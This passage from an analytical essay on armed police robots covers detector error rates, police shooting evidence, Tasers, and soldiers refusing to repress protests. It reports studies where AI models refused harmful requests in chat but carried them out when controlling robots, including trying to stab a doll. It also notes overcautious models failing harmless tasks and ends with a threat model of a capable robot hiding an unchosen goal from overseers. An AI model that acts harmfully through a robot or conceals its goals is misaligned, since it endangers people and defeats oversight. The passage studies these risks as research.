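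Detectors also miss real guns. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's gun detection system did not react to his gun. It did react when armed police ran in, according to Safe Schools for Alex's *It flagged a bag of chips it missed the gun*, a newsletter by the father of a boy killed in the 2018 Parkland shooting. Investigators blamed the camera's position relative to the shooter. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Nashville later installed a similar system in all its schools, and that by March 2026 it had found at least six guns.

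Unlike these cases, New York police's 2024 test of Evolv's walk-through scanners at 20 subway stations provides an error rate. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4.3%. The scanners found no guns, but City Limits reports that they found 12 knives. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were for a weapon of any kind.

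As with surveillance software that looks for a few dissidents, even a far better detector would mostly flag unarmed people if few people carry guns. In an invented example, one person in a crowd of 10,000 has a gun, and the detector catches 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of unarmed people. It will almost certainly flag the armed person, but it will also flag about ten of the 9,999 others, so roughly 9% of its alarms are true.

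The share of alarms that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people who are armed, *s* is the share of armed people the detector flags, and *f* is the share of unarmed people it flags. The table applies this formula to the same hypothetical detector in different settings, and then to one with the New York scanners' false-alarm rate. Both detectors flag 99% of armed people.

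| People who are armed | True alarms if 0.1% of unarmed people are flagged | True alarms if 4.3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 96% |

The top row applies to a robot patrolling a shopping street, where acting on an alarm would usually mean using force on someone with a phone or an umbrella. The bottom row may apply to a robot that police send to a house after hearing shots. The risk of such mistakes is a strong reason to keep autonomous force out of patrol work, whether or not it is acceptable in a siege. Even a true alarm would not justify force in the many US states where people may lawfully carry a gun.

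### Intent, surrender and bystanders

A man with a gun in a school corridor could be the attacker, a plainclothes officer or a teacher who has just taken the gun from a student. There seems to be no public test of whether software can tell these apart. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested four AI systems on 118 minutes of British body-camera footage from 27 recordings. The systems had to list events, such as an officer handcuffing someone or using a Taser, and write down who said what. The share of reported events with no support in the footage ranged from 13.6% for the best system to 29.5% for the worst.

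The best system also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example to a member of the public instead of an officer. A robot that made this mistake might treat a bystander's threat as the suspect's. All the systems did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, which is what a robot would hear at a riot. The set of recordings is small and comes mostly from news outlets, so it has more dramatic incidents than ordinary police work. Newer models may do better, but a robot would have to interpret the scene as it happened, while these systems could process a recording afterward.

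Robots may also make people's intentions harder to judge. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, point out that US law can let a person use force against a robot if he reasonably believes it is about to hurt him, even if he is wrong. He may destroy it, because a robot is property and has no right to defend itself. They were writing mainly about machines such as delivery robots, and a court might be less lenient with someone who smashed a police robot during an arrest. Still, a man who swings a bat at a robot out of fear might not mean to harm anyone.

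Surrender is just as hard to define in advance. Zhu and colleagues describe an old US case, *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another and then stepped back. The court treated stepping back as a sign that he had left the fight, so he could lawfully defend himself when the other man attacked him with a knife. People understand such signals from long experience. Software could learn many of these signals from video, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether a robot would notice a man lowering a knife and stop in time.

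The available tests of harm to bystanders concern war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and checked their recommendations against the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying 92% of the time. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. Models usually broke the law because they failed to identify that a rule applied, and they made worse decisions in cities than in open country. An earlier test, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), found that the older model Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulated conflict, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5.

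The three models in WARBENCH small enough to run on a laptop complied only 31% to 39% of the time and took about half a minute to decide. Compressing them to run faster made them worse, and one then complied only 7.5% of the time. This counts against the argument that robots need autonomy in case they lose their radio link, since a robot without a link can use only the software it carries. However, two of the three models dated from 2024, and small models have been improving quickly.

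### Putting current models in control of a robot

A police robot might run software written for one task or a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. Companies train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have begun to test whether this training still works when the model controls a robot.

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks. One was to "stab the thing that's not the bread", where the other object on the table was a baby doll. Another was to mix ammonia and bleach, which produces a poisonous gas. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated robot arm, they refused 18% to 25% of the time, depending on how they controlled it. Six of the models then ran a real robot by setting the position of its grippers,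 and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

Sometimes the model did not recognize the object, as when two models mistook the doll for some kind of bag. But in three trials GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and tried to stab it anyway. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the same model had refused to do it in text. The timing of the refusals is more worrying for policing. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the model had started the task, which suggests that models check for harm at the beginning and seldom check again. A police robot that did this could miss a surrender. Designers could make it check several times a second, though that would help only if the model recognized what it saw.

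Results were more mixed in a second test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave models harmless instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as telling them to put a knife down when the only free surface was a child's toy box. Across six models, the rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% when the model answered a question in chat to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable rise. In 73% of the dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead.

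The two studies disagree about closed models. Sun and colleagues tested only closed models, and each refused less often once it controlled a robot. The studies used different tasks and controls, and it is not clear which difference matters. The result for open-weight models should concern police in any case, because a force that did not want to depend on an AI company would probably choose one. Alt also found that the safest models sometimes failed to finish harmless tasks. A police robot that was too cautious might fail to intervene in a stabbing.

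*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models in a simulated medical setting carried out harmful instructions 54.4% of the time on average. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, the only test here that used police material, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) asked three commercial models 75 questions drawn from Korean police manuals. The answers fell well short of what police experts wanted, but the questions were mostly about investigations and procedure, and one of the models was GPT-4, which is now very old.

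There seems to be no public test that compares a current model's decisions on force with officers' decisions in the same realistic police encounters. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Nothing in these tests contradicts that, but they do not show how well a machine built and trained for police work would do.

### How well officers judge

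Machines should be compared with actual officers, some of whose mistakes are terrible. In November 2014, a Cleveland officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had a toy gun, within about two seconds of arriving. The 911 caller had said the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not pass this on.

US police shoot and kill roughly 1,000 people a year, according to the Washington Post database that Axon used for its estimates. About 6% of those people were unarmed, and police killed Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. Nobody keeps a national count of mistaken shootings. The share who were unarmed is a poor substitute, because an unarmed man may be strangling someone, and an armed man may pose no threat if, for example, he is asleep in his car.

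Officers' record looks better when one also counts the encounters that end without a shot. Surveys by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics suggest that around 50 million people a year have some contact with police, so officers fatally shoot about one in every 50,000 of them. Even a very low error rate could therefore be far too high for robots. If they replaced officers in all these encounters and wrongly killed one person in 100,000, they would wrongly kill 500 people a year.

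But most of those contacts are traffic stops and requests for help, where there is little to misjudge. Officers do much worse in dangerous encounters. In New York police shootings from 1998 to 2006, officers hit their target with 18% of their shots in gunfights and 30% when nobody was shooting back, according to a RAND Corporation review. In 2012, two New York officers killed a gunman outside the Empire State Building and wounded nine bystanders with bullets and fragments. A machine could very likely aim better. Supporters have a stronger case on marksmanship than on judgment, however, and better aim is no improvement if the robot shoots the wrong person.

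Evidence on racial bias in the decision to shoot is more mixed than the overall figures suggest. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll et al., 2007) tested police officers and members of the public with a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Both groups reacted faster when the target fit the stereotype, for example when an armed man was Black. The public was also more willing to shoot Black targets than white ones, but the officers were not. *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James et al., 2016) tested 80 officers in a more realistic simulator and found that they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. Officers in an experiment know they are being watched, which may make them more careful.

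Police records show real decisions, but only about people whom police chose to stop. The economist Roland Fryer found that Black and Hispanic people were over 50% more likely than white people to face some kind of force short of shooting in their encounters with police, but he found no racial difference in shootings. Dean Knox and colleagues (2020) replied that if officers stop Black people on weaker grounds than white people, the records will include more Black people who posed little threat, and comparisons within those records will understate the bias.

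A robot would be easier to test for racial bias. Researchers could show its software the same scene thousands of times and change only the person's skin color, which they cannot do with an officer. They would still need access to the software, and the test would not cover where police chose to send the robot.

### What happened when Chicago's police got Tasers

Axon and other supporters expect less-lethal robots to replace guns. Police departments hoped Tasers would do the same, and the best test of that hope comes from Chicago. Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers there carried Tasers. The department then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compared the change in patrol officers' use of force after that date with the change among sergeants, who already had Tasers.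 This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups at once, such as a rise in crime. The study used records of 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, of which 733 involved firearms.

Patrol officers' Taser incidents rose from 0.02 to 0.55 a month per 100 officers. For the first two and a half years, officers mostly used Tasers in addition to other force, and total force incidents rose by about 10%, though this estimate is only marginally significant. In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers with material that covered health risks and their own legal liability in more detail. After that, officers began to use Tasers in place of both milder and harsher force, and total incidents fell to about 14% below what Ba and Grogger would have expected without the policy.

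Officers benefited most, since they were less likely to be injured in an incident in both periods. Neither injuries to civilians nor the share of incidents involving Black or Hispanic people changed measurably in either period.

Ba and Grogger found no evidence that Tasers reduced shootings, and a shorter version of their study, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019), reached the same conclusion. This is only weak evidence that Tasers have no effect, because shootings were too rare, even in Chicago, for the study to detect anything but a very large effect. The figures for the period after retraining imply that firearm use fell by about a third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of around a fifth. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes Axon's estimate that a better Taser could prevent about 40% of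 fatal shootings.

Other studies that Ba and Grogger review have similar limits. When officers faced potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the 32 without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 who had them, but this was a training exercise. After the Washington State Patrol adopted Tasers, its use-of-force incidents rose from 269 in 2005 to 469 in 2007, but nobody has shown that the Tasers caused the increase. Researchers use the term "lazy cop syndrome" for the worry that officers will shock people they could have talked to.

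Robots armed only with Tasers could reduce shootings more than giving Tasers to officers did, because an officer with a Taser still carries a gun and may reach for it when the danger is greatest. But police could still send a robot to shock someone whom an officer would have talked down, and the Chicago results suggest that whether this happens depends a lot on training.

### Armored vehicles, tactical units and cameras

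Police have usually acquired heavier equipment for rare emergencies, and then used it for other things. In *War Comes Home* (2014), the ACLU examined more than 800 deployments of SWAT teams by 20 US agencies. Only 7% were for hostage-takings, barricaded people or active shooters, the emergencies police say they need such teams for. In 79%, the team was serving a search warrant, usually for drugs.

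It is harder to say whether the equipment itself leads to more killing. Casey Delehanty and colleagues (2017) studied counties in four states that received surplus military gear, including armored vehicles, from the federal government. They estimated that police in a county with the most gear killed more than twice as many people a year as police in one with none. But departments that expect violence may ask for more gear, and Anna Gunderson and colleagues (2021) later found that the federal records behind such studies were unreliable. An armored vehicle can also save a life by letting officers wait behind it, and the studies don't distinguish that use from use in a raid.

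Drones probably prevent some uses of force by keeping officers away. Operators of Chula Vista's unarmed drones close many calls without sending anyone, so no officer is there to use force. But the city's figures only cover officer visits, so they can't confirm that force has declined.

Research on body cameras shows why early results should be treated with caution. Supporters of robots expect complete recordings to make police more careful, and police departments bought cameras partly for that reason. One randomized trial found that force was about half as likely on shifts when officers wore cameras. Mustafa and Husain note that a later review of many studies found no consistent effect. They add that recordings can hold police to account only if someone watches them, and that 814 London officers produced 12,212 hours of video in a year.

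### Does distance make force easier?

Many opponents of armed robots expect operators to use force more readily because they are far from the people they hurt. The best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. When that person was in another room, 65% of the volunteers continued to the highest level. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when the volunteers had to press his hand onto a shock plate.

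Milgram also varied the distance between the participant and the experimenter. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, obedience fell to about one in five participants. The operator of a police robot may sit in a control room, far from the suspect and a few feet from his commander, while an officer on the street is often close to the suspect and far from his commander. Both differences would make it easier for the operator to carry out an order to use force.

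However, Milgram's volunteers were in no danger, while an officer facing an armed man may shoot out of fear. Distance removes that fear along with some of the sympathy. A screen also doesn't always make the other person seem unreal. Military drone crews may watch someone for days before a strike and then see the result in detail. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) found that US Air Force drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. This suggests remote work can be distressing, but not that it makes anyone less willing to fire.

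An operator's distance probably has opposite effects in different situations. An operator may well be more patient than an officer when dealing with a lone armed man. Officers have less to fear from an unarmed crowd, and seeing people's faces may be what restrains them. I expect distance to do the most harm with remote-controlled tear gas, but there are no good comparisons of operators and officers in either situation.

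An autonomous robot has no operator who could feel reluctant to use force. A person decides only whether to send it, and that person is further away than an operator would be and may not know whom the robot will meet.

### What a fair trial would measure

Researchers could reduce much of this uncertainty without letting a robot hurt anyone. Police could run the software on live video from real calls, with no weapon connected, and record what it would have done. Reviewers could later compare its decisions with the officers', without knowing which were which, using everything learned afterward. This would reveal many false alarms, but not how people would have reacted to a robot. For that, researchers would need to stage encounters with actors and put officers, remote operators and autonomous software through the same scenes. Some actors should surrender halfway through, and some of the emergency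 calls should be wrong, as the one about Tamir Rice was by the time it reached the officers. Researchers should count the attackers a robot failed to stop as well as the people it wrongly used force against.

A trial on real calls should include unarmed robots. If police sent officers alone to some calls and armed robots to others, and fewer people died in the second group, the benefit could have come from the camera, the loudspeaker and the extra time rather than the weapon. Comparing unarmed, remote-operated and autonomous robots would show what each step adds.

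The trial should also count injuries and uses of force across a whole city, not only per call. A robot might hurt people in a smaller share of its calls but still hurt more people in total if police sent it to three times as many. The trial should run for several years, because anyone who stopped measuring in Chicago in 2011 would have concluded that Tasers increased the use of force.

The hardest problem is that wrongful killings are rare. If a robot completes *n* encounters without one, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. San Francisco's drones had answered about 4,000 incidents by August 2026. If they had been armed and had killed no one wrongfully, that record would rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,300. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, a robot would need about 300,000 encounters without a wrongful death, and a major software update partway through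 could mean starting the count again.

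## How often soldiers and police refuse to act against their own people

The political case against armed robots depends on soldiers and police sometimes refusing to repress their own people. Historically, when a ruler badly needed them, soldiers have held back about as often as they have fired. There is much less evidence of refusal by police, who usually obey.

### When protests outgrow the police

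*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) gives the most direct count. It lists 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demanded an autocrat's removal, his police could not contain it, and he needed the army. The table is a tally from that list. A "loyalty shift" means that the army stayed in its barracks or openly backed the protesters.

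| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 (one too recent to score) |

Rulers still fell in 12 of the 19 cases where they got the crackdown they wanted, most often because regime insiders turned against them. But a country was far more likely to become a democracy if its army had shifted its loyalty.

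Croissant and colleagues excluded campaigns that had met little repression, so police had already used force in these cases. Grewal (2023) notes in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* that police regularly agree to repress protests, while armies are deadlier and less predictable. Refusal has worked as a restraint about half the time among soldiers but seldom among riot police, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove more restraint than replacing riot police. However, police can also fail because there are too few of them, and a ruler with enough police robots might never have to risk the army's refusal.

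### Do soldiers bring rulers down or desert the losing side?

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. This happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

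They also estimated that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by 46. If a campaign had a 20% chance of success without defections, this would raise it to about 92%. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the pair's 2011 book, gives a figure that is easier to interpret, a 60% increase in the probability of success.

Neither figure shows that defections cause success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so one on the last day counts the same as one in the first week. For this reason, they warn that their method cannot establish causality. Croissant and colleagues count Romania in December 1989 as a loyalty shift, although the army changed sides only when the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was losing control of the capital. Days earlier, soldiers had killed dozens of people in the city of Timișoara.

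Singh's *Seizing Power*, a study of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, helps explain why soldiers might wait like this. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, soldiers can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore tend to win when they can make their victory look inevitable.

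A captain facing a crowd has much the same problem. He may go to prison or be shot if he refuses while the other units obey, and he may stand trial under a new government if he obeys while they refuse. He and the other units will therefore watch one another. So a movement that seems to be winning probably attracts defections, which then help it win.

For the argument about robots, it matters whether the ruler could have survived if his forces had obeyed. Individual cases give some idea of this, but totals cannot.

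### A general's refusal in Beijing

On May 18, 1989, after students had filled Tiananmen Square, China's leadership ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armored vehicles from his 38th Group Army into Beijing by May 20. A video of his secret court-martial leaked in 2025. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a transcript, and Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to March 17, 1990.

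Xu told the court that he had asked which weapons his troops would carry and learned that they included heavy machine guns. He objected that this was a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He said that if the leaders had to use force, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He added that the battle lines are clear in a war, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". Witnesses recalled him saying that whoever carried out the order might become a sinner of history.

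But Xu did not try to stop his army. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to its political commissar and said he would not command the operation himself. In court, he said he had thought the unit should carry out the order but had been unwilling to take part himself. He received five years in prison, a sentence that *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient.

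The 38th Group Army went into Beijing without the general who had refused to lead it. Residents blocked the first columns, and the leadership brought in more units from around the country. On the night of June 3, soldiers, including those of the 38th, began shooting their way to Tiananmen Square. They killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternizing with demonstrators, but no whole unit joined the protests.

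When Xu refused, the leadership lost a commander but no troops. A ruler can survive many such refusals if there is time to replace each person who refuses. The authorities never made Xu's refusal public, so other units did not learn of it in a way that might have encouraged them to follow him.

### Leipzig, Moscow and Madagascar

Leipzig, East Germany, avoided a violent crackdown without a mutiny. On October 9, 1989, four months after the Beijing killings, about 70,000 people marched around the city center. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, though some militiamen had not turned up, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. As the crowd grew, Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior party leader, said he would call back, but Hackenberg could not wait and told his forces to hold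 back unless marchers attacked them. Krenz called after the march had passed.

East Germany's ruler, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later under pressure from colleagues who feared that his hard line would bring them all down. His government had the weapons to stop the march and might have survived for some time if it had used them. The marchers were saved because one person after another hesitated, not wanting to be responsible for a massacre, and because the crowd was much larger than anyone had planned for.

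In Moscow, officers turned against a coup they had initially joined. On August 18, 1991, hard-liners confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1993), Mikhail Moiseev, whom Gorbachev dismissed as chief of the General Staff just after the coup, claimed that General Pavel Grachev had supplied the paratroopers and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov the aircraft to carry them. Moiseev had reason to blame officers who benefited from the coup's failure, but both men had taken part before they turned against the plotters.

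By the night of August 20, tens of thousands of people had surrounded the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, was leading the resistance. Members of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, did not want to storm it. Three young men died in a clash with armored vehicles nearby, and Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister and one of the plotters, then withdrew the troops. This fits Singh's account well, since the plotters no longer looked certain to win. It is weaker evidence of officers' scruples, because in October 1993, when Grachev was Yeltsin's defense minister, tanks shelled the same building to defeat Yeltsin's opponents in parliament.

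In Madagascar, soldiers openly refused to act against protests over water and power cuts that began in late September 2025. The UN soon counted at least 22 dead, some killed by security forces and others in looting. The president, Andry Rajoelina, put the number at 12. On October 11, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army personnel and logistics unit, called on all forces to reject orders to shoot and escorted protesters into the capital's main square. Rajoelina fled within days. On October 14, a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army was taking power.

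An obedient robot force might well have kept Rajoelina in office, at least for a time. The protesters had not defeated his police and had gone more than two weeks without reaching that square. But the soldiers who protected the protesters also seized the government, and their unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

### Iran in January 2026

Iran's forces obeyed when ordered to suppress the protests that began with a shopkeepers' strike on December 28, 2025, and spread to more than 200 cities. On January 8, the government cut off the internet and telephones. In the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), witnesses say that commanders issued shoot-to-kill orders between eight and nine that evening. Iran Human Rights found that 91% of the deaths it could date took place on January 8 and 9. Its report, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع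 احتجاجات يناير بإيران*, adds that many people who went out on the second day did not know how many had died on the first. By January 13, the protests had largely ended.

Estimates of the number killed in Iran's protest crackdown run from about 3,000 to more than 30,000. The government says 3,117. *Iran protest death toll exposed* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 of the dead by name and regards this as a minimum. HRANA, a US-based group, counted over 7,000, with nearly 12,000 more cases under review. TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) notes that HRANA's counts were accurate in earlier unrest. The Center for Human Rights in Iran (September 2026) reports that a UN mission could not establish a total but had strong grounds to believe it was significantly higher than the official figure. The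 mission also found that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity.

Iran had several of the conditions that are supposed to make soldiers refuse to fire on protesters. Its army is full of conscripts, the crowds were huge and drawn from the whole population, and commentators openly doubted that the regime would last. But most of the shooting did not depend on conscripts. Witnesses cited by the Center for Human Rights in Iran blamed the Revolutionary Guards, a separate army created to protect the regime, and the Basij, its volunteer militia. OSW's *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026) says that the regular army guarded government buildings and that up to 5,000 Shia militiamen reportedly came from Iraq to help. Isolated accounts described soldiers refusing to fire, but RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* found few credible signs of high-level defection.

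### What makes refusal more likely

Croissant and colleagues report how many armies fired under various conditions, and the figures for armies without each condition follow by subtraction.

| Condition | Armies that fired where it was present | Where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler chose officers by ethnicity, sect, region or similar ties | 11 of 17 | 8 of 23 |
| Army had a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 | 5 of 15 |
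| Ruler had a rival force to balance the army | 12 of 28 | 7 of 12 |
| Protesters came from many parts of society | 15 of 34 | 4 of 6 |

With so few cases, any of these differences could be due to chance. The differences for ethnic selection and past abuses are at least in the expected direction. Fear of a later trial can make soldiers more or less willing to kill for a ruler. It gives an army that has committed no abuses a reason to avoid them, but an army that has already tortured and killed for him may expect to stand trial if he falls, and so has a reason to go on killing.

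*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) found that conscript armies were no less likely than volunteer ones to use violence against protesters, and that governments were more likely to deploy them. It examined more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. One possible reason is that rulers send conscripts only where they expect them to obey. Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026), which Margulies co-wrote, adds that the draft seldom produces a cross-section of society, because governments exclude groups they distrust and richer families pay fees or bribes to keep their sons out.

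People may still rely on conscripts to hold their fire. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, reminded some Algerians in an online survey that their army consisted largely of conscripts. Those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. If Margulies and Johnson are right, people who protest because they expect conscripts to show restraint could be killed.

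There is better evidence that soldiers are more likely to hold back when the crowd is peaceful. During Algeria's mass protests of 2019 and 2020, when the army never fired on the crowds, Grewal surveyed 2,235 people who said they were current or former military personnel. He recruited them through Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical. Their answers suggested that the army held back partly because protesters were nonviolent and friendly to soldiers, and partly because it regarded its repression in the 1990s as a mistake. Respondents were more willing to repress the protests when reminded that protesters wanted civilian control of the army, or that Russia, the army's main arms supplier, backed the regime.

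Larger campaigns are probably also more likely to produce defections. In his notes on Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine reports that about 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns did so. But large campaigns are also the most likely to be winning already.

### How rulers avoid the soldiers who might refuse

Rulers know that soldiers and police may refuse to act against their own people, so they choose whom to send. In 1980, the South Korean dictator Chun Doo-hwan sent troops from his own region, Kyongsang, to crush an uprising in Kwangju, in the rival region of Cholla, and hundreds died. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited foreign Sunnis to police a mostly Shia population. Syria's Bashar al-Assad filled sensitive military posts with relatives and members of his own Alawite minority, then used his most loyal units against protesters who were mostly Sunni.

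Separate forces are even more common. Of the 40 rulers in Croissant and colleagues' study, 28 had at least one agency to spy on the army or counterbalance it. This often backfires because the army resents its rival. In 16 of those 28 cases, the army shifted its loyalty or staged a coup. But if the separate force does the shooting, as in Iran, the ruler only needs the army not to intervene.

Governments also try to change how soldiers see the crowd. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian regime reaching out to the regular army* quotes analysts who thought Iran had begun calling protesters terrorists to make its forces more willing to shoot and less likely to defect. OSW estimates that about 500 members of the security forces died, which would have made the label easier to believe. Cutting communications may also help governments, because it hides killings from protesters and can stop a soldier in one city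 from hearing that a unit in another has refused.

These methods have drawbacks that robots might not have. A loyal minority can supply only a limited number of young men, and foreign fighters want something in return. Soldiers can also desert after a crackdown has begun, as large numbers did in Syria.

### Disobedience that does harm

An army that can refuse to massacre civilians can also overthrow an elected government. In January 1992, Algeria's army canceled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and the civil war that followed killed more than 200,000 people. Egypt's army removed the dictator Hosni Mubarak during mass protests in 2011, and removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, during new mass protests in 2013. In four of the six coups that Croissant and colleagues studied, a new dictator replaced the old one. Koehler and Albrecht found that generals who stage coups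 during popular uprisings mostly do so to preserve the authoritarian system.

Even armies that side with the people may expect a reward. Croissant and colleagues found 14 countries where a shift in the military's loyalty led toward democracy. In half of them, the military gained significant privileges in the process.

Soldiers and police also hurt people without orders. In May 1970, members of the Ohio National Guard shot and killed four students at Kent State University during a protest against the Vietnam War, and no investigation has established that anyone told them to fire. Some American sheriffs let lynch mobs take Black prisoners out of their jails, which was also a refusal to enforce the law against their neighbors.

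### How much would robots take away?

Suppose obedient robots had fired in all 21 of the 40 cases in which the army shifted its loyalty or staged a coup, and rulers had then survived as often as they did after real crackdowns. By a rough calculation, about eight of the 21 rulers would have kept power for at least a year, whereas only two did. In the 15 cases in which the army shifted its loyalty, the country would have been a democracy five years later in about four, instead of 12.

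These numbers are too high if soldiers mostly deserted rulers who had already lost. They could also be too low. Some crackdowns failed because soldiers mutinied partway through, as in Venezuela in 1958, and obedient robots would not mutiny. The count also leaves out rulers who never ordered a crackdown because they expected their forces to refuse.

If robots replaced soldiers, some people would lose much more protection than others. Robots would have changed little for the people whom Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot in January 2026, since the regime found enough men to do it. People whose soldiers are least willing to shoot them would lose the most, in places like Tunisia, where the army backed the protesters in 2011 and the dictator fled. Established democracies probably belong in that group, although their soldiers' willingness to shoot has seldom been tested.

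## How a machine's intelligence changes who controls it

A ruler gains from replacing soldiers with robots only if the robots obey him. That depends on the kind of machine. A bomb robot with a camera obeys whoever holds its controller. A robot that can act on a command like "restore order in the square" has to interpret it, and does so in the way its developers trained it to.

The table compares five kinds of machine, from the simplest to the most capable. Isaacs and colleagues describe a similar range, up to "executive control". At that level, an operator sets a high-level goal and the robot works out how to reach it.

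| Machine | Who in effect commands it | Who must cooperate | Likely misuse | Likely failure | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-operated | The operator and his superior | An operator for every machine or every few machines | An unlawful order to a willing operator | Lost link or operator's mistake | Watch the operators and read their logs |
| Fixed trigger | Whoever sets and places it | Installers and maintenance crews | Placing it where people have a right to be | Fires at anything that trips it | Take one apart |
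| Picks targets within a set task | Whoever sets the task and whoever trained it to recognize a target | A few supervisors and engineers | Changing what counts as a target | Every copy makes the same mistake | Run it on thousands of scenes and count errors |
| Interprets general orders | The person giving orders, within limits set by the trainers | One person giving orders, plus the trainers | Lying to it or retraining it | Misreads the order | Stage orders, read its reasoning and inspect its training |
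| More capable than its overseers | Whoever trained it, if the training worked | Perhaps one person | Giving it a hidden master | Pursues a goal nobody chose and conceals this | No reliable method yet |

### Controllers and trip wires

If a gang steals a remote-operated robot and its controller, the robot works as well for the gang as it did for the police. The main restraint on the use of a remote-operated robot is that the operator can refuse an order. Outsiders can check on operators fairly well, because an inspector can sit in the control room, read the record of who gave the robot which commands, and question the operators separately.

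East Germany used fixed triggers against its own citizens. From the early 1970s, its border troops fitted the fence facing West Germany with tens of thousands of SM-70s, explosive charges that fired steel fragments along the fence when someone disturbed a wire. The device could not distinguish a person from a deer. Some border guards missed on purpose or fled west themselves. The SM-70 was a trap rather than a robot, but it could do neither, and robots might give other rulers the same advantage.

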